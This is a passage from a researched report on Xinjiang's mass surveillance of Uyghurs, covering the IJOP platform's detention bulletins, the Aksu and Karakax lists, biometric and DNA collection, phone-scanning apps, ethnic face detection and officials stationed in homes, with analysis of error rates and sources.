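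The Xinjiang Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) records what officials did with the people the platform flagged. Between 19 and 25 June 2017, the platform notified officials in four southern prefectures of 24,412 suspicious people. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64 per cent, to "education and training", the official term for the camps. They placed 706 in criminal detention and 2,096 under preventive surveillance, and were "temporarily unable" to detain another 5,508.

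None of the four outcomes covers people whom officers checked and cleared. If officers cleared anyone, those people must be among the 419 whom these figures leave out, fewer than 2 per cent of the total. The figures cover only one week, in the most heavily Uyghur part of Xinjiang, near the start of the mass detentions. Some of the prefecture figures in the English translation do not add up, though those for the camps do.

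Two other bulletins show how the lists came about. The committee's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) listed 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account at least three times with the same identity card. Officials wanted a report on detentions within three days. *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017) concerned Zapya, an app for sending files directly between phones. The platform had identified 1,869,310 Uyghur users, about one in six of all Uyghurs in the region, and singled out 40,557 of them by combining use of the app with other "harmful" tags. The breakdown of these tags mentions 26,602 criminal detainees but only 32 people who had joined terrorist organisations. The translation leaves it unclear whether these were the users or people they knew.

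The Aksu List, a spreadsheet titled "List of IJOP Trainees", gives the reasons for individual detentions. It covers more than 2,000 people from one part of Aksu prefecture whom officials detained between mid-2016 and late 2018. An anonymous source sent it to Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, which passed it to Human Rights Watch. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of the names as close relatives. Officials had detained one woman on the list, "Ms. T", for "links to sensitive countries". The list records, to the second, four calls she received from a foreign number in March 2017. When researchers called that number, her sister answered.

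Officials detained one man for studying the Quran in the 1980s and letting his wife wear a veil some twenty years later. They detained a woman for one trip to Kashgar and one overnight stay in Hotan, both in 2013. Some entries give the person's youth as a reason. About a tenth of the entries, just over 200, mention terrorism or extremism, but officials accused none of these people of committing, supporting or planning violence. Four-fifths of them were on the list because of a relative. Only about 40 people, or 2 per cent of the whole list, had apparently downloaded or shared forbidden material themselves. The list covers only people who went to the camps, so it cannot show how many others officials let go.

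The Urumqi police database contains some of those other cases. It holds 52 gigabytes of records, close to 250 million rows, from software made by the Shanghai company Landasoft. Many of its reports date from 2017 to 2019. One of its search codes groups Uyghurs with terrorists and former convicts, while the database has none for Han Chinese. One police precinct received 40 notifications from the IJOP in 2018, far fewer than one would expect from the previous summer's lists, though a single notification could concern many people.

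In one of these cases, the platform ordered police to investigate a group called "Travelers" on the messaging app WeChat, where a relative of an alleged extremist had seen an offer of free travel. The group had more than 200 members from Muslim minorities. Police rounded up one man, who had never heard of the group, and wrote that they had no suspicion of him. They confiscated his phone anyway and had local officials watch his household. In another case, police investigated and cleared a woman whose school friend had gone to Stanford University. Officers in Urumqi could therefore reach their own conclusions, but they sometimes had people watched even when they did not suspect them.

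### Bad data and invented answers

Many of the flags in June 2017 came from muddled records. The Party committee complained that some people on its lists had moved away, that phones were registered in other people's names and that some identity papers belonged to the dead. It called people whom officers could not check "risks within risks" and told officials to pursue them harder, whereas ordinary police work would treat these problems as faults in the data. The committee was more lenient with people of status. A public employee with nothing against them could settle the matter by giving their employer a written guarantee.

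The equipment made mistakes too. A former police officer told Kang that cameras often misidentified people, which he discovered when he checked their identity cards. Leaked emails show Landasoft's engineers rushing to fix a software fault so that the authorities could release hundreds of people the software had classed as high-risk.

China's police had similar trouble elsewhere. Wang's colleagues at Human Rights Watch quote a researcher for the Chinese police who complained that there was "so much more speculation than actual application" in big data. Basic records were incomplete, and different companies had built databases that did not work together. The IJOP was meant to solve this problem by joining the databases, but that could not correct the faults in each one.

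People also introduced errors. An official who had worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that he and his colleagues could not finish their missions if they took them all seriously. When the system lost track of a villager, they would visit him and suggest an explanation, such as that he had been working in the fields for the last few days. If he said yes, they entered it and left. The official said they were tired, perhaps troubled by conscience, and that "everyone wants to leave". In Urumqi, the police had to ask residents to stop sending worthless tips, such as reports of children urinating in a lift.

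The tired officials' mistakes spared people, whereas the quotas of 2017 had the opposite effect. In both periods, the answers in the database reflected what was convenient for officials as well as what people had done. A more advanced system later trained on these records would learn the officials' habits.

### A test that is right 99 per cent of the time

Even with perfect records, searching a large population for a rare kind of person produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1,300 of Xinjiang's 13 million Turkic Muslims, or one in 10,000, are dangerous, and that a test correctly classifies 99 per cent of the dangerous people and 99 per cent of the harmless ones.

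The test flags 1,287 of the 1,300 dangerous people and misses 13. It also flags 129,987 harmless people, 1 per cent of the other 12,998,700. Only about one in a hundred of the roughly 131,000 people on the list is dangerous. If the test were right 99.9 per cent of the time, the list would still contain ten harmless people for every dangerous one. The two groups would be equal in size only at 99.99 per cent. Nothing in the IJOP's rules suggests that it came anywhere near such accuracy, since people have many innocent reasons to change a phone number or use more electricity.

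Investigation can in principle correct most of such a system's false flags. If officers examined everyone on the list independently, and were also right 99 per cent of the time, they would clear about 98 per cent of the people on it, leaving 1,274 dangerous people and about 1,300 harmless ones. In southern Xinjiang in June 2017, officers cleared fewer than 2 per cent. Their checks were not independent, because they knew what the platform had flagged and what their superiors expected.

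The imaginary test would have flagged about 131,000 people in one screening, but officials interned roughly a million. Their instructions suggest that they were targeting far more than a few dangerous people. In Bulletin No. 20 the Party committee ordered that anyone whom officials could not immediately clear of suspicion should go to "concentrated training" for further screening. Quotas went further by fixing the number of arrests in advance, and the platform helped choose whom to arrest. Abliz told Kang that the authorities would rather seize thousands of innocent people than let one criminal escape.

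The authorities did want some kinds of accuracy. They wanted to be sure that a phone belonged to the person using it, and they fixed at least one fault that had put people in the wrong class. Human Rights Watch concluded from the Aksu List that the camps served as preventive detention, holding people until officials were sure of their loyalty. If "dangerous" meant devout, well connected abroad or insufficiently loyal, the people the authorities sought were not rare, and the platform was probably fairly good at finding them.

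The base-rate calculation is therefore strong evidence against the official claim that the system targeted criminals "with precision", but it does not show that the system failed as a means of control. The Xinjiang government told Kang that it uses surveillance to combat terrorism and crime and does not target any ethnic group. That is hard to reconcile with deducting points from people for being Uyghur.

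False alarms may even have helped the authorities. A man whose phone the police had searched told Human Rights Watch that people were frightened because nobody knew which apps or websites were forbidden. People who don't know what is forbidden tend to avoid anything that might be, and many interviewees said they had stopped discussing anything of substance with their families.

### American software and a Chinese copy

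The platform began as a tool for sharing intelligence, developed after Chinese military theorists studied the US Army's use of information technology in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Urumqi riots of 2009 prompted the effort in Xinjiang. Three engineers who then worked for the regional government told Kang that officials blamed the police for missing the warning signs. The police already used products from IBM, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft, but their databases were not connected. So officials set out to combine records from banks, railways and phone companies, and demanded information on suspects' relatives going back three generations.

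American companies saw a market. Within weeks of the riots, IBM published a pamphlet that mentioned the violence and promised Chinese officials that its technology could "prevent problems before they happen". In 2011 IBM bought i2, a program for analysing police intelligence, and licensed Landasoft to sell it to the Chinese police. Landasoft then made its own version, and one of its project managers wrote in an email that "the platform is developed based on i2". Landasoft signed contracts with the Xinjiang police in the autumn of 2015, and Kang reports that its software powered the IJOP.

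Human Rights Watch named a CETC subsidiary as the supplier, based on tenders. Both companies may have been involved, since Wang calls the IJOP a "system of systems", and a large contractor could have built the whole system while Landasoft provided the analysis software.

IBM told Kang that it had cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, had banned sales to the police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and had no record of anyone selling i2 to the Xinjiang police. The leaked emails and marketing posts show Chinese agents selling it there. Both accounts could be true if the sales went through middlemen whose customers IBM did not record. Amazon said that Landasoft had used its cloud services briefly and not for the crackdown. Microsoft said that Landasoft had used its cloud through a self-service website, since closed.

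Oracle and Microsoft supplied server and database software for the IJOP, VMware supplied cloud software, and the program that sorted people was a copy of an American one. Engineers said they could not replace the foreign software at the time because it performed better and fitted the systems the police already had. But Xinjiang's own officials decided that a beard or a phone call abroad was suspicious. This evidence supports a narrower claim about the IJOP than Kang's conclusion that American companies "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state. Sales from the United States slowed sharply from 2019, after sanctions, and Chinese companies have since built on the American technology and in some cases replaced it.

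### Later uses and a copy in Ningxia

By 2018 and 2019 officials were using the platform for much more than detention. Human Rights Watch found government reports that officials consulted it when vetting applicants for police jobs and anti-poverty programmes, and when choosing model members of the Communist Party. In Turpan, in eastern Xinjiang, they used it to select politically reliable people for transfer to factories elsewhere in China.

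The leaked police records that show how the platform operated date from 2019 and earlier, but it still appears to be in use. Campaign for Uyghurs (2026), an advocacy group, describes it in the present tense as a system that automatically assesses risk and prompts detention. It worked in much the same way in 2017, when officials had quotas to fill and camps to send people to. Now that fewer people are entering the camps, a flag may lead to questioning, a refused passport or an ordinary criminal case.

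CETC also sold the platform outside Xinjiang. A procurement document from January 2020 describes an IJOP for Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, a region further east where many of China's Hui Muslims live. The price was 281 million yuan, about what Xinjiang was offering 5,000 assistant police for a year's work. It is unclear how the police in Yinchuan have used the platform.

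## Collecting DNA, faces and phone contents

The IJOP linked its records through national identity card numbers. To use those records at a checkpoint, police had to be sure that the card belonged to the person carrying it. From 2016 the Xinjiang authorities collected people's DNA, blood types, fingerprints, voice samples, and images of their faces and irises, which, unlike a card, could not be lent or left at home. Police also searched phones to see what people read, watched and sent to one another.

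### Blood samples from free health checks

The clearest evidence of this collection is a set of guidelines that the government of Aksu circulated in July 2017 and published on its website. Human Rights Watch's *China: Minority Region Collects DNA from Millions* (2017) includes a translation. The regional authorities told officials to collect photographs, fingerprints, iris scans, blood types and DNA from everyone aged 12 to 65. They set no age limit for "focus personnel", meaning people they considered a political threat, or for these people's immediate families.

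Party officials and police took the photographs, fingerprints and iris scans at people's homes or at central collection points. Health workers took the blood during Physicals for All, a free annual check-up that the region had offered since 2016. They sent the blood types and cards carrying blood samples to the county police, who made DNA profiles from the samples.

The collection was meant to be permanent. Police had to check that a person's biometric record was complete before handling any household registration matter, such as a passport application or a school place. People registered in Xinjiang but living elsewhere in China had to give their data too.

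The state news agency Xinhua reported that 18.8 million people had a check-up in 2017. The total for 2016 and 2017 was nearly 36 million, according to *China uses DNA to track its people. The US is helping*, SBS's reprint of a 2019 *New York Times* report. Xinjiang then had about 24.5 million people, so many must have gone twice. Dirks (2022) notes in *Mass DNA Collection in the Tibet Autonomous Region from 2016–2022* that the programme had recorded 53.8 million visits by 2019.

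None of these figures is a count of DNA samples. Byler's *Ghost World* treats the 18.8 million as people whose biometric data the government had collected. *Inside China's DNA dragnet*, a report from the Australian think tank ASPI, says the programme reached nearly everyone in the region. Dirks more cautiously describes the number of DNA samples as unknown but probably in the millions.

Evidence from Tibet supports this caution. ASPI believed that a similar check-up programme there was a cover for collecting biometric samples from almost the whole population. Dirks later found no clear evidence that the check-ups were mainly for security. The Tibetan police had run a separate DNA programme, which reached between a quarter and a third of the population. A blood test at a clinic is therefore weak evidence that the police were collecting DNA. The evidence is stronger for Xinjiang because the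 guidelines required clinics to send the blood to the police.

Personal accounts fit the guidelines. Officials took blood from Tahir Imin, a 38-year-old Uyghur man, scanned his face, recorded his voice and took his fingerprints. They did not examine his heart or kidneys, and when he asked for the results, they told him he had no right to them. Others may have benefited more medically, since the programme included ultrasound scans and heart tests, and Chinese newspapers described patients whose serious illnesses it had uncovered.

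The check-up was officially voluntary, but a man from Kashgar told Human Rights Watch that his neighbourhood committee had demanded that everyone attend, and that refusing would have looked like a "thought problem", or political disloyalty. A Kazakh woman quoted in New Lines Institute's *The Global Implications of Re-education Technologies in Northwest China* said a village leader had openly threatened to send people to the camps if they refused to give biometric data.

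### Two official answers

When Human Rights Watch published the guidelines in December 2017, a foreign ministry spokesman, Lu Kang, dismissed its report as one of many "false allegations". But the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, confirmed that the city of Korla was putting residents' DNA, iris and blood-type data into a local database, according to *China dismisses HRW report on alleged Xinjiang rights violation as false* (Bhaya, 2017), an article for the state broadcaster CGTN. The newspaper quoted a professor who said that the collection harmed nobody and that the government had a right to protect national security.

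The Xinjiang government later told *The New York Times* that it did not collect DNA in the check-ups, and that the DNA machines it had bought were for "internal use". This denial is narrower because it does not rule out collecting DNA in other ways, but it still contradicts the guidelines, which specify Physicals for All as the place to take the samples.

### What DNA adds

The different kinds of biometric data have different uses, and some are much more useful for surveillance than others.

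| Data | What police can do with it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | Confirm who someone is; match a print left on an object | The person has to touch something |
| Iris scan | Confirm who someone is, very reliably | The person usually has to face a scanner at close range |
| Face image | Recognise people from a distance without their knowledge | Poor light, odd angles and ageing cause errors |
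| Voice sample | Recognise a speaker in a recorded call | Noise and short recordings cause errors |
| Blood type | Rule out a match | Millions of people share each type |
| DNA | Identify a person from a trace; find that person's relatives | Requires laboratory work |

Of these, only DNA reliably reveals family relationships. A child inherits half of its DNA from each parent, so police can compare two profiles to see whether they belong to a parent and child or to siblings. If a man has left the country or avoided every check-up, his brother's sample can still help identify him. As Dirks points out, a DNA database also covers relatives who never gave a sample, including children not yet born.

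Between 2014 and 2016, police in Henan, a province in central China, took DNA from 5.3 million men, about 10 per cent of the male population, and analysed the Y chromosome. Fathers pass this chromosome to their sons almost unchanged, so a man shares his Y profile with his brothers, his father's brothers and even distant cousins in the male line. Because a match points to a family rather than one man, the police also drew up family trees for nearly all of the province's male lines to narrow the search. ASPI reports that the samples and trees together covered 98.71 per cent of Henan's men.

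From late 2017 police extended this method to much of China, and ASPI estimates that they sought samples from 35 to 70 million men. In Xinjiang the authorities tried to sample everyone, which cost more but covered women too and could identify individuals directly. They already knew who most people's relatives were from household registers, so DNA would have added the most information where those registers were wrong or incomplete.

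Chinese police scientists also tried to infer ethnicity from DNA. In 2014 researchers from the Ministry of Public Security described a way to tell Uyghurs from Indians, using 40 Uyghur samples and others from the laboratory of Kenneth Kidd, a Yale geneticist. Kidd said he had thought the samples were for ordinary joint research. Thermo Fisher, an American company that had sold DNA sequencers to the Xinjiang police, said in February 2019 that it would stop selling its equipment in Xinjiang. That year Offord reported in *China Is Using DNA from Uighurs to Predict Physical Features* that other researchers were trying to predict a person's appearance from Uyghur DNA, and that American scientists were doing similar work.

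There is little sign that officials used DNA to choose whom to send to the camps. The reasons officials in Aksu recorded for detaining people were mostly phone calls, journeys, prayers and relatives.

### Searching phones for forbidden files

The police got much more information to act on from phones. They forced residents of Urumqi to install an app called Jingwang Weishi, or Clean Net Guard, and routinely put another app, Fengcai, on travellers' phones at border crossings. Staff at checkpoints also plugged phones into scanners. In Prospect's *Big Brother vs China's Uighurs*, one woman said the police scanner could recover deleted data and showed a green code when it found nothing "extremist".

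In 2018 the Open Technology Fund, an American organisation that supports internet freedom, took apart the Clean Net Guard app and found that it collected the phone's identifying numbers, compared the phone's files with a list and reported any matches to the authorities. Byler writes that the app monitored everything people said, read and wrote on their phones, which is a broader claim than the technical evidence supports.

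The app compared files by their MD5 hashes. An MD5 hash is a string of 32 characters that a standard formula computes from a file's contents. Exact copies of a file have the same hash, but changing a single byte produces a different one. This let the app check a phone quickly without carrying copies of the forbidden files. It could not detect a new sermon, or a known one that someone had shortened or compressed. A match did not show whether the owner had ever opened the file.

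Human Rights Watch's *China: Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) examines the list, which the organization found in the leaked Urumqi police database. In March 2018 it had about 50,000 entries for files that the police considered "violent and terrorist". Some showed beheadings by drug cartels or the Islamic State. Others were Quran readings, wedding songs, a documentary about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, and two episodes of a popular Chinese travel show that mentioned the war in Syria. Nearly all the hashes also appeared in a longer list that *The New York Times* had extracted from Fengcai, so both apps probably used the same master list.

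The database also held the results of Clean Net Guard's searches, which the researchers recognised because the format exactly matched the output the Open Technology Fund had described. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, the app made nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones, in a city of 3.5 million people. On average, it searched each phone about once a month. It found forbidden files on about 1,400 phones, or roughly one in 860.

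Human Rights Watch sorted the matches by file name and police label, counting first files and then phones. It rounded some numbers to protect the source of the leak.

| Content | Share of about 1,000 different files | Share of about 1,400 phones |
|---|---|---|
| Common religious material | 57% | 12% |
| Violent or gruesome material | Nearly 9% | Nearly 42% |
| Calls for violence | 4% | 4% |
| Openly political material | Not given | 6% |
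| Could not identify | 28% | 48% |

The shares of phones add up to more than 100 per cent because one phone could hold several kinds of file. Violent material was on more than three times as many phones as common religious material was. Human Rights Watch emphasised that most of the files were common religious material, but counting files gives a misleading picture of whose phones the app flagged. The forbidden files included readings of all 114 chapters of the Quran, so a few devout people could account for many of the religious files.

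People share violent videos out of horror or curiosity, so having one does not show that someone is violent. The researchers identified files calling for violence on only about 56 of 1.2 million phones. They could not identify the files on nearly half of the flagged phones, so the true number may be higher.

The number of matches may have been low partly because people had already destroyed or hidden such files. By then many Uyghurs knew what a search could lead to. Some buried their phones in the desert or burned their memory cards, and others froze memory cards containing Islamic texts inside dumplings, hoping to recover them later. The app detected only exact copies, which would also have kept the number down. It is unclear from the results how much each cause contributed, but if people were deleting religious recordings out of fear, the searches were having the effect the authorities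 intended even when they found nothing.

According to Prospect, five or more copies of unauthorised religious teachings could lead to a criminal charge, while fewer could mark a person as a "pre-criminal" who needed re-education. A former detainee told Human Rights Watch about a 60-year-old cellmate who had sent a religious recording to his daughter, who passed it to a friend. The father received six years in prison and the daughter three.

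### How a scan stopped Vera Zhou

Vera Zhou, the student whom guards stopped at a shopping mall in 2019, belonged to the Hui, a Chinese Muslim group. In 2017 she had come home from the United States to Kuytun, a town in northern Xinjiang, to see her boyfriend. Police noticed that she had used a virtual private network to get round China's internet controls and reach websites such as her university email. They held her for several months with 11 other women in a cell in a former police station. After her release, she needed permission from the police and her neighbourhood watch unit to visit other parts of town.

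At the mall, the system used Zhou's identity card to identify her, and the camera could check that the card was hers. The alarm sounded because the police had restricted her movements. PEN/Opp's *Robots Are Watching Us* describes a similar stop on a trip to see a film, where the machine alerted the police when she swiped the card. Scanning her face may therefore have mattered mainly because it prevented her from using someone else's card.

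The neighbourhood officials let Zhou off with a warning, but the alarm frightened her. Her father had told her that another card check could send her back into detention, and she had already begun to stay at home most of the time. Byler describes a similar case from 2017, when a young Uyghur called Alim set off an alarm at a mall. The guards let him in, but police from the nearest street-corner station arrested him within minutes and told him to "just stay at home" if he wanted to avoid detention. Zhou eventually got her passport back and returned to Seattle in September 2019.

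Recognising someone on the street is much harder than checking a face against a card at a gate, which takes only one comparison. Software for a street camera must compare each passer-by with everyone on a watch list. Suppose it wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. With a watch list of 300,000 people, and if the errors are independent, an innocent passer-by's chance of a false match is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^300,000, or about 26 per cent. Operators can require a closer match, but the software will then miss more of the people they want.

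In a 2017 plan that ChinaFile examined, officials in Shawan, a county near Kuytun, called for software that could check faces against a list of 300,000 people in 0.8 seconds, although the county had only about 200,000 inhabitants. Technicians would be able to set how close a match had to be. But only 70 of the 4,791 planned cameras were for face recognition, and the officials wanted those 70 in crowded places with clear entrances and exits, including mosques.

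At a police station, Zhou saw screens on which red squares marked the faces of people crossing the street. The squares show that software has detected a face, but not necessarily that it has identified the person. Some specialists have argued that Chinese surveillance works mostly by threat, citing a system in Shenzhen that could not keep up with jaywalkers' faces. Byler accepts part of this criticism but thinks it underestimates surveillance in Xinjiang, where automated searches for religious content online led to many detentions. The evidence on facial recognition is mixed. In 2019 the Shawan police still needed to "debug" their system so that staff would no longer have to check legal residents by hand.

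### Software that looks for Uyghur faces

Several Chinese companies went further and built software to detect whether a face was Uyghur. Unlike ordinary face recognition, it sorts people by ethnicity without identifying them. Developers have to train it separately, on thousands of faces that people have labelled by ethnicity. Healy (2021) collected the evidence in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, written for IPVM, an American research group that covers the surveillance industry.

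Much of the evidence of face recognition aimed at Uyghurs comes from the companies' own websites. A Huawei report from January 2018 records that a "Uyghur alarm" made by Megvii, a face-recognition company, had passed a test on Huawei equipment. Dahua, a camera maker, advertised "real-time Uyghur warnings" for the police. The police also asked for such functions. A draft standard from the Ministry of Public Security included the categories "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur", and tenders from cities far from Xinjiang, such as Yulin in the south and Suqian in the east, named Uyghurs.

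The software's performance is poorly documented. Huawei's test showed that the alarm ran on its equipment, but not how often the alarm was right. A guide from the cloud company Kingsoft gives a figure of 48.7 per cent for the software's confidence that one sample face was Uyghur. This is not an accuracy rate and does not measure performance across many faces.

Software that flags Uyghur faces was probably more useful outside Xinjiang than inside it. In Kashgar, where most people are Uyghur, it would raise alarms almost constantly. It would add little at checkpoints, because identity cards already record ethnicity and guards often waved Han people through without a scan. In eastern cities it could pick out the few Uyghurs on the street, but because they are rare there, even a small error rate would make most of the alarms false.

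The government denies ethnic targeting. An article in the state-run China Daily says that Xinjiang's surveillance measures are not aimed at any particular ethnic group, and a list of rebuttals in the same newspaper compares them to British street cameras and face scans at American airports. Face recognition is common in other countries, but the comparison does not explain why Chinese police issued tenders for software that distinguishes Uyghurs from Han.

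### Collecting once and checking every day

Shawan's purchases show that a single round of biometric collection is cheap. The county police sought 82 iris scanners for 1.4 million yuan, and 52 face-image devices and 32 fingerprint machines for another 1.2 million. That comes to 13 yuan per inhabitant, or about two US dollars. This excludes staff time and DNA analysis, but most of the data stay useful for years, and DNA profiles for life.

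Checking people every day costs far more than buying the scanners. Shawan agreed to pay 105 million yuan, or 525 yuan per inhabitant, to build its camera system, and then 17.7 million yuan a year for ten years to maintain it. The county also recruited at least 490 assistant police, who would have cost about 27.6 million yuan a year at the average wage in the region's job adverts. Maintenance and assistants together would have cost about 227 yuan per inhabitant every year, about 17 times the one-off price of the scanners per inhabitant.

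Phone searches required much less police work than gates and screens. Clean Net Guard made about 40,000 searches a day on phones that residents had bought themselves, and on average it flagged only about five new phones a day for the police to follow up. Gates and screens needed staff all the time, even when no alarm sounded. Baimurat, a former assistant policeman from Qitai county, said in an interview quoted by ChinaFile that he and his colleagues had to watch the monitors constantly, and that their superiors punished them if they looked away.

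## Officials posted to villages and homes

The Xinjiang government sent its own employees into people's homes to watch and question them. The visits were meant to uncover what cameras and phone searches could not, such as who prayed after dinner, who had taught a child the Quran, or whether a woman resented her husband's arrest. By 2018 more than a million officials were doing this for part of the year, about ten times the estimated number of police. The authorities used notes from the visits to help decide whom to send to the internment camps and whom to release.

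### Village work teams

In February 2014 Zhang Chunxian, Chen Quanguo's predecessor, began a three-year campaign to send 200,000 officials from government agencies, state companies and public institutions into the villages. Its Chinese name, *fanghuiju*, is short for a slogan about visiting the people, benefiting them and bringing their hearts together. In *The Karakax List*, Zenz (2020) traces the method to Tibet, where Chen began sending 100,000 officials into villages in November 2011. He argues that the main aim in Xinjiang was to gather intelligence.

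Chen kept the teams and tightened their discipline. They had to be in place by about the beginning of March each year, so a posting lasted most of a year. In 2017, some members had to stay in the village over Chinese New Year for the first time. The mass detentions began about a month after the March 2017 deadline, and Zenz thinks the leadership had waited for the teams to arrive.

Under instructions issued in Hotan prefecture in February 2017, each official, village police officer and team member was responsible for 40 households. They were to visit homes during the day, then meet in the evening to go over what they had heard and write a report. They were also to draw on groups of ten households whose members had to watch and report on one another.

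A spreadsheet from a township in Yarkand county shows what the teams recorded. They counted places of worship, religious books and women who washed the dead according to Islamic custom. They listed men who had once worn long beards, women who had once worn veils, and people who had sold their property and left. They grouped residents by decade of birth and marked each one as a "focus", "average" or "trustworthy" person. Teams elsewhere also used the label "untrustworthy" for people who had done nothing criminal but whom officials found hard to judge.

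The label determined how officials treated the household afterwards. Seven or eight people, with police, visited "focus" and "untrustworthy" households, while four or five without police visited the others. A handbook from Yarkand told officials to put cameras near the homes of "untrustworthy" people, so in these cases an official's opinion decided where the camera went.

The teams also entered what they learned into the IJOP, and often had to investigate the people it flagged. A team's own suspicion could therefore come back to it looking like a computer's finding. In 2017, the team in a Lop county village of 154 households reported that the number of people in criminal detention had risen since January from 6 to 16, and the number in "education and training" from 6 to 21. Together, that was almost one person for every four households. The team credited both notifications from above and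 its own investigations, so it is unclear how many of these people it had found itself.

### Five days every two months

Chen launched the Becoming Family programme on 17 October 2016. At first, about 110,000 officials visited families in the mainly Uyghur south every two months. In December 2017, the authorities sent more than a million officials to spend a week in people's homes, mostly in the countryside. Human Rights Watch reported that in early 2018 the authorities made these stays regular, with officials spending at least five days in homes every two months.

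Several other sources confirm the figure. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, describes a February 2018 notice in which the Party's United Front Work Department in Xinjiang made the same rule compulsory for officials. A Xinjiang official quoted in The Irish Times' *‘Become family’* gave the same minimum and added that superiors were pressing for longer and more frequent stays. The Xinjiang Documentation Project's *The “Jieqin” Campaign* summarises Chinese master's theses that support the programme and also describe six five-day visits a year. Some places demanded more, and a Kashgar official quoted in The New Arab's *Male Chinese officials sleep with Uighur hosts* put the stays at up to six days.

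| Where the rule or description comes from | Length of stay | Days a year |
|---|---|---|
| United Front notice for all of Xinjiang, February 2018 | 5 days every two months | 30 |
| Ili prefecture, official document, April 2018 | 5 days every two months | 30 |
| Chinese master's theses | 6 visits of 5 days | 30 |
| Kashgar official | Up to 6 days every two months | Up to 36 |
| Wensu county, from March 2018 | At least 8 days a month | At least 96 |
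| Bayin'gholin prefecture | Each family hosts for up to 14 days a month | Up to 168 for the family |

Thirty days a year is therefore a sound figure for what the regional government required of each official. Using Human Rights Watch's figure of 1.1 million officials, the programme took 33 million days a year. If a full-time employee works 250 days a year, that is the work of 132,000 people, more than Zenz and Leibold's estimate for the whole Xinjiang police force in 2017.

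The real total could be higher, since counties like Wensu asked for three times as much time, or lower, since some officials surely stayed for less time than they reported. Officials could also sometimes take part without missing work. In Wensu, they finished at the office, then took their own bedding to a villager's house for the night.

One of the theses puts the number of host families at 1.5 million by the end of 2017. Dividing 33 million days among them gives each family an average of 22 days a year. The programme occupied nearly the entire civil service, yet an official was in the average home on only about 6 per cent of days. Officials also had to contact their hosts every day by phone or WeChat.

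The officials, most of them Han, had to live, eat, study and work with their hosts, and pay them 20 to 50 yuan a day for food and lodging. They taught Mandarin, explained Party policy, swept yards, planted seedlings and helped people apply for benefits, whether or not their hosts had asked. They recorded where family members had their household registration, what they thought of politics and how religious they were. They also had to report and correct anything "unusual", which could mean a dirty house, heavy drinking or strong faith.

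Some of the visitors' methods were simple. *Ideological Transformation* (Anderson, Morgret and Szadziewski, 2020), a study for the Uyghur Human Rights Project, quotes Byler on how a visitor could offer the host a cigarette or a beer, or hold out a hand to someone of the opposite sex and watch for a flinch. A visitor could also bring minced meat for dumplings and see whether anyone asked what kind it was. Byler had good access for an outsider. For *Violent Paternalism* he spoke to Han civilians who had made such visits, and to their friends and relatives, some of whom he had known since 2011.

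Human Rights Watch found no evidence that families could refuse. The arrangement was dangerous for women whose husbands were in detention. Kalbinur Sidik, the Urumqi teacher, said in a CNN report carried by KVIA that the man assigned to her home wanted her to sleep with him when he was drunk. He hugged her but went no further, which she believes was because her husband was there.

### Grid staff in the towns

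In towns the government already had people on every street. Zenz told the US House subcommittee that Urumqi had divided its 875 neighbourhoods into 6,281 grids, with an estimated 86,000 people working in them. That is about 14 people per grid, or one for every 41 of the city's 3.5 million residents. The 86,000 include regular police, assistant police and volunteers in red armbands, so adding them to the police figures would count many people twice. Volunteers may also have worked only a few hours a week.

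Grid staff did not live with the people they watched. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes the usual arrangement in China. Each grid has a supervisor, a police officer and assistants, who record incidents and information about residents on a phone. The records go straight to a command centre, which can send reinforcements. Qu's *Extending Grassroots Power and Mobilizing the People* reports that grid leaders in Xinjiang also had to organise patrols and pool information about "enemies" with police posts and the heads of the ten-household groups.

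In theory, neighbourhood committees were voluntary bodies that provided local services, but in practice they had much greater powers. The Strategist, a site run by ASPI, describes the case of Anayit Abliz, an 18-year-old whom the authorities caught using a file-sharing app in 2017. They sent him to a camp, and his neighbourhood committee later "sentenced" him to three years in prison. While he was in detention, officials from the committee visited his family six times in one week to see how they were behaving and whether they were emotionally stable.

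### The Karakax List

The Karakax List, a leaked document from Karakax county in Hotan prefecture, shows why officials took an interest in a family's emotions. The 137-page table covers 311 people who had been in the camps and had relatives abroad who had not come back. Officials from eight neighbourhood offices in the county town compiled it, mostly between 2017 and early 2019. Zenz matched 337 people named in it with identity numbers in other government files and a leaked company database, which rules out invented numbers. He concedes that a forger with a stock of real numbers could still have produced the list, though the forger would also have needed to know the campaign's procedures in detail.

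Officials described three "circles" around each detainee: relatives, friends and neighbours, and the people who had taught the detainee about religion. They noted who prayed and fasted, who else was in detention and how each relative was behaving. They then gave an opinion on whether the person should stay in the camp.

The most common reason for detention, which Anderson and colleagues counted 115 times, was having too many children or having them too close together. Another 91 entries describe the detainee as an "unsafe" person born in the 1980s, 1990s or 2000s, the same age groups that appeared in the village teams' spreadsheets. In one such case, officials gave no other reason for the detention and later wrote that the person had no extreme religious thoughts.

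The family's behaviour mattered most when officials considered release. Zenz found that officials mentioned it in about 60 per cent of all cases, and in 67 per cent of those where the detainee had not already been released. They recommended releasing one man, then changed their minds, partly because his relatives had been late for flag-raising ceremonies. A second man had to stay because he bore a grudge over his brother's paralysis and might seek revenge. In another case, a boy told visiting officials that his mother was out, and they suspected her of avoiding them.

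In the latest entries, officials recommended 74 per cent of the 311 for release and another 13 per cent for release after at least one year. They recommended that the rest stay in detention or face something harsher. Detainees with a religious reason on file were twice as likely as average to be in this last group. In Zenz's statistical model, religion was the only recorded reason with a clear effect, and most of the variation remained unexplained. He attributes that variation largely to how officials thought the detainees and their families had changed. Some of it may reflect differences between officials, since eight offices wrote the opinions.

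Anderson and colleagues also argue that the list proves that Becoming Family visits sent people to the camps. That is likely, but their evidence is thin. They cite only Case 221, in which a visiting "big sister" or "brother" reported someone for wearing a headscarf, and elsewhere they say that the detainee in Entry 221 was interned for travelling and living with an unauthorised imam. The list is much better evidence of the neighbourhood offices' power. It covers only people whom the authorities had already detained, so it cannot show how many unfavourable notes did not lead to detention.

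### Exhausted officials and staged photographs

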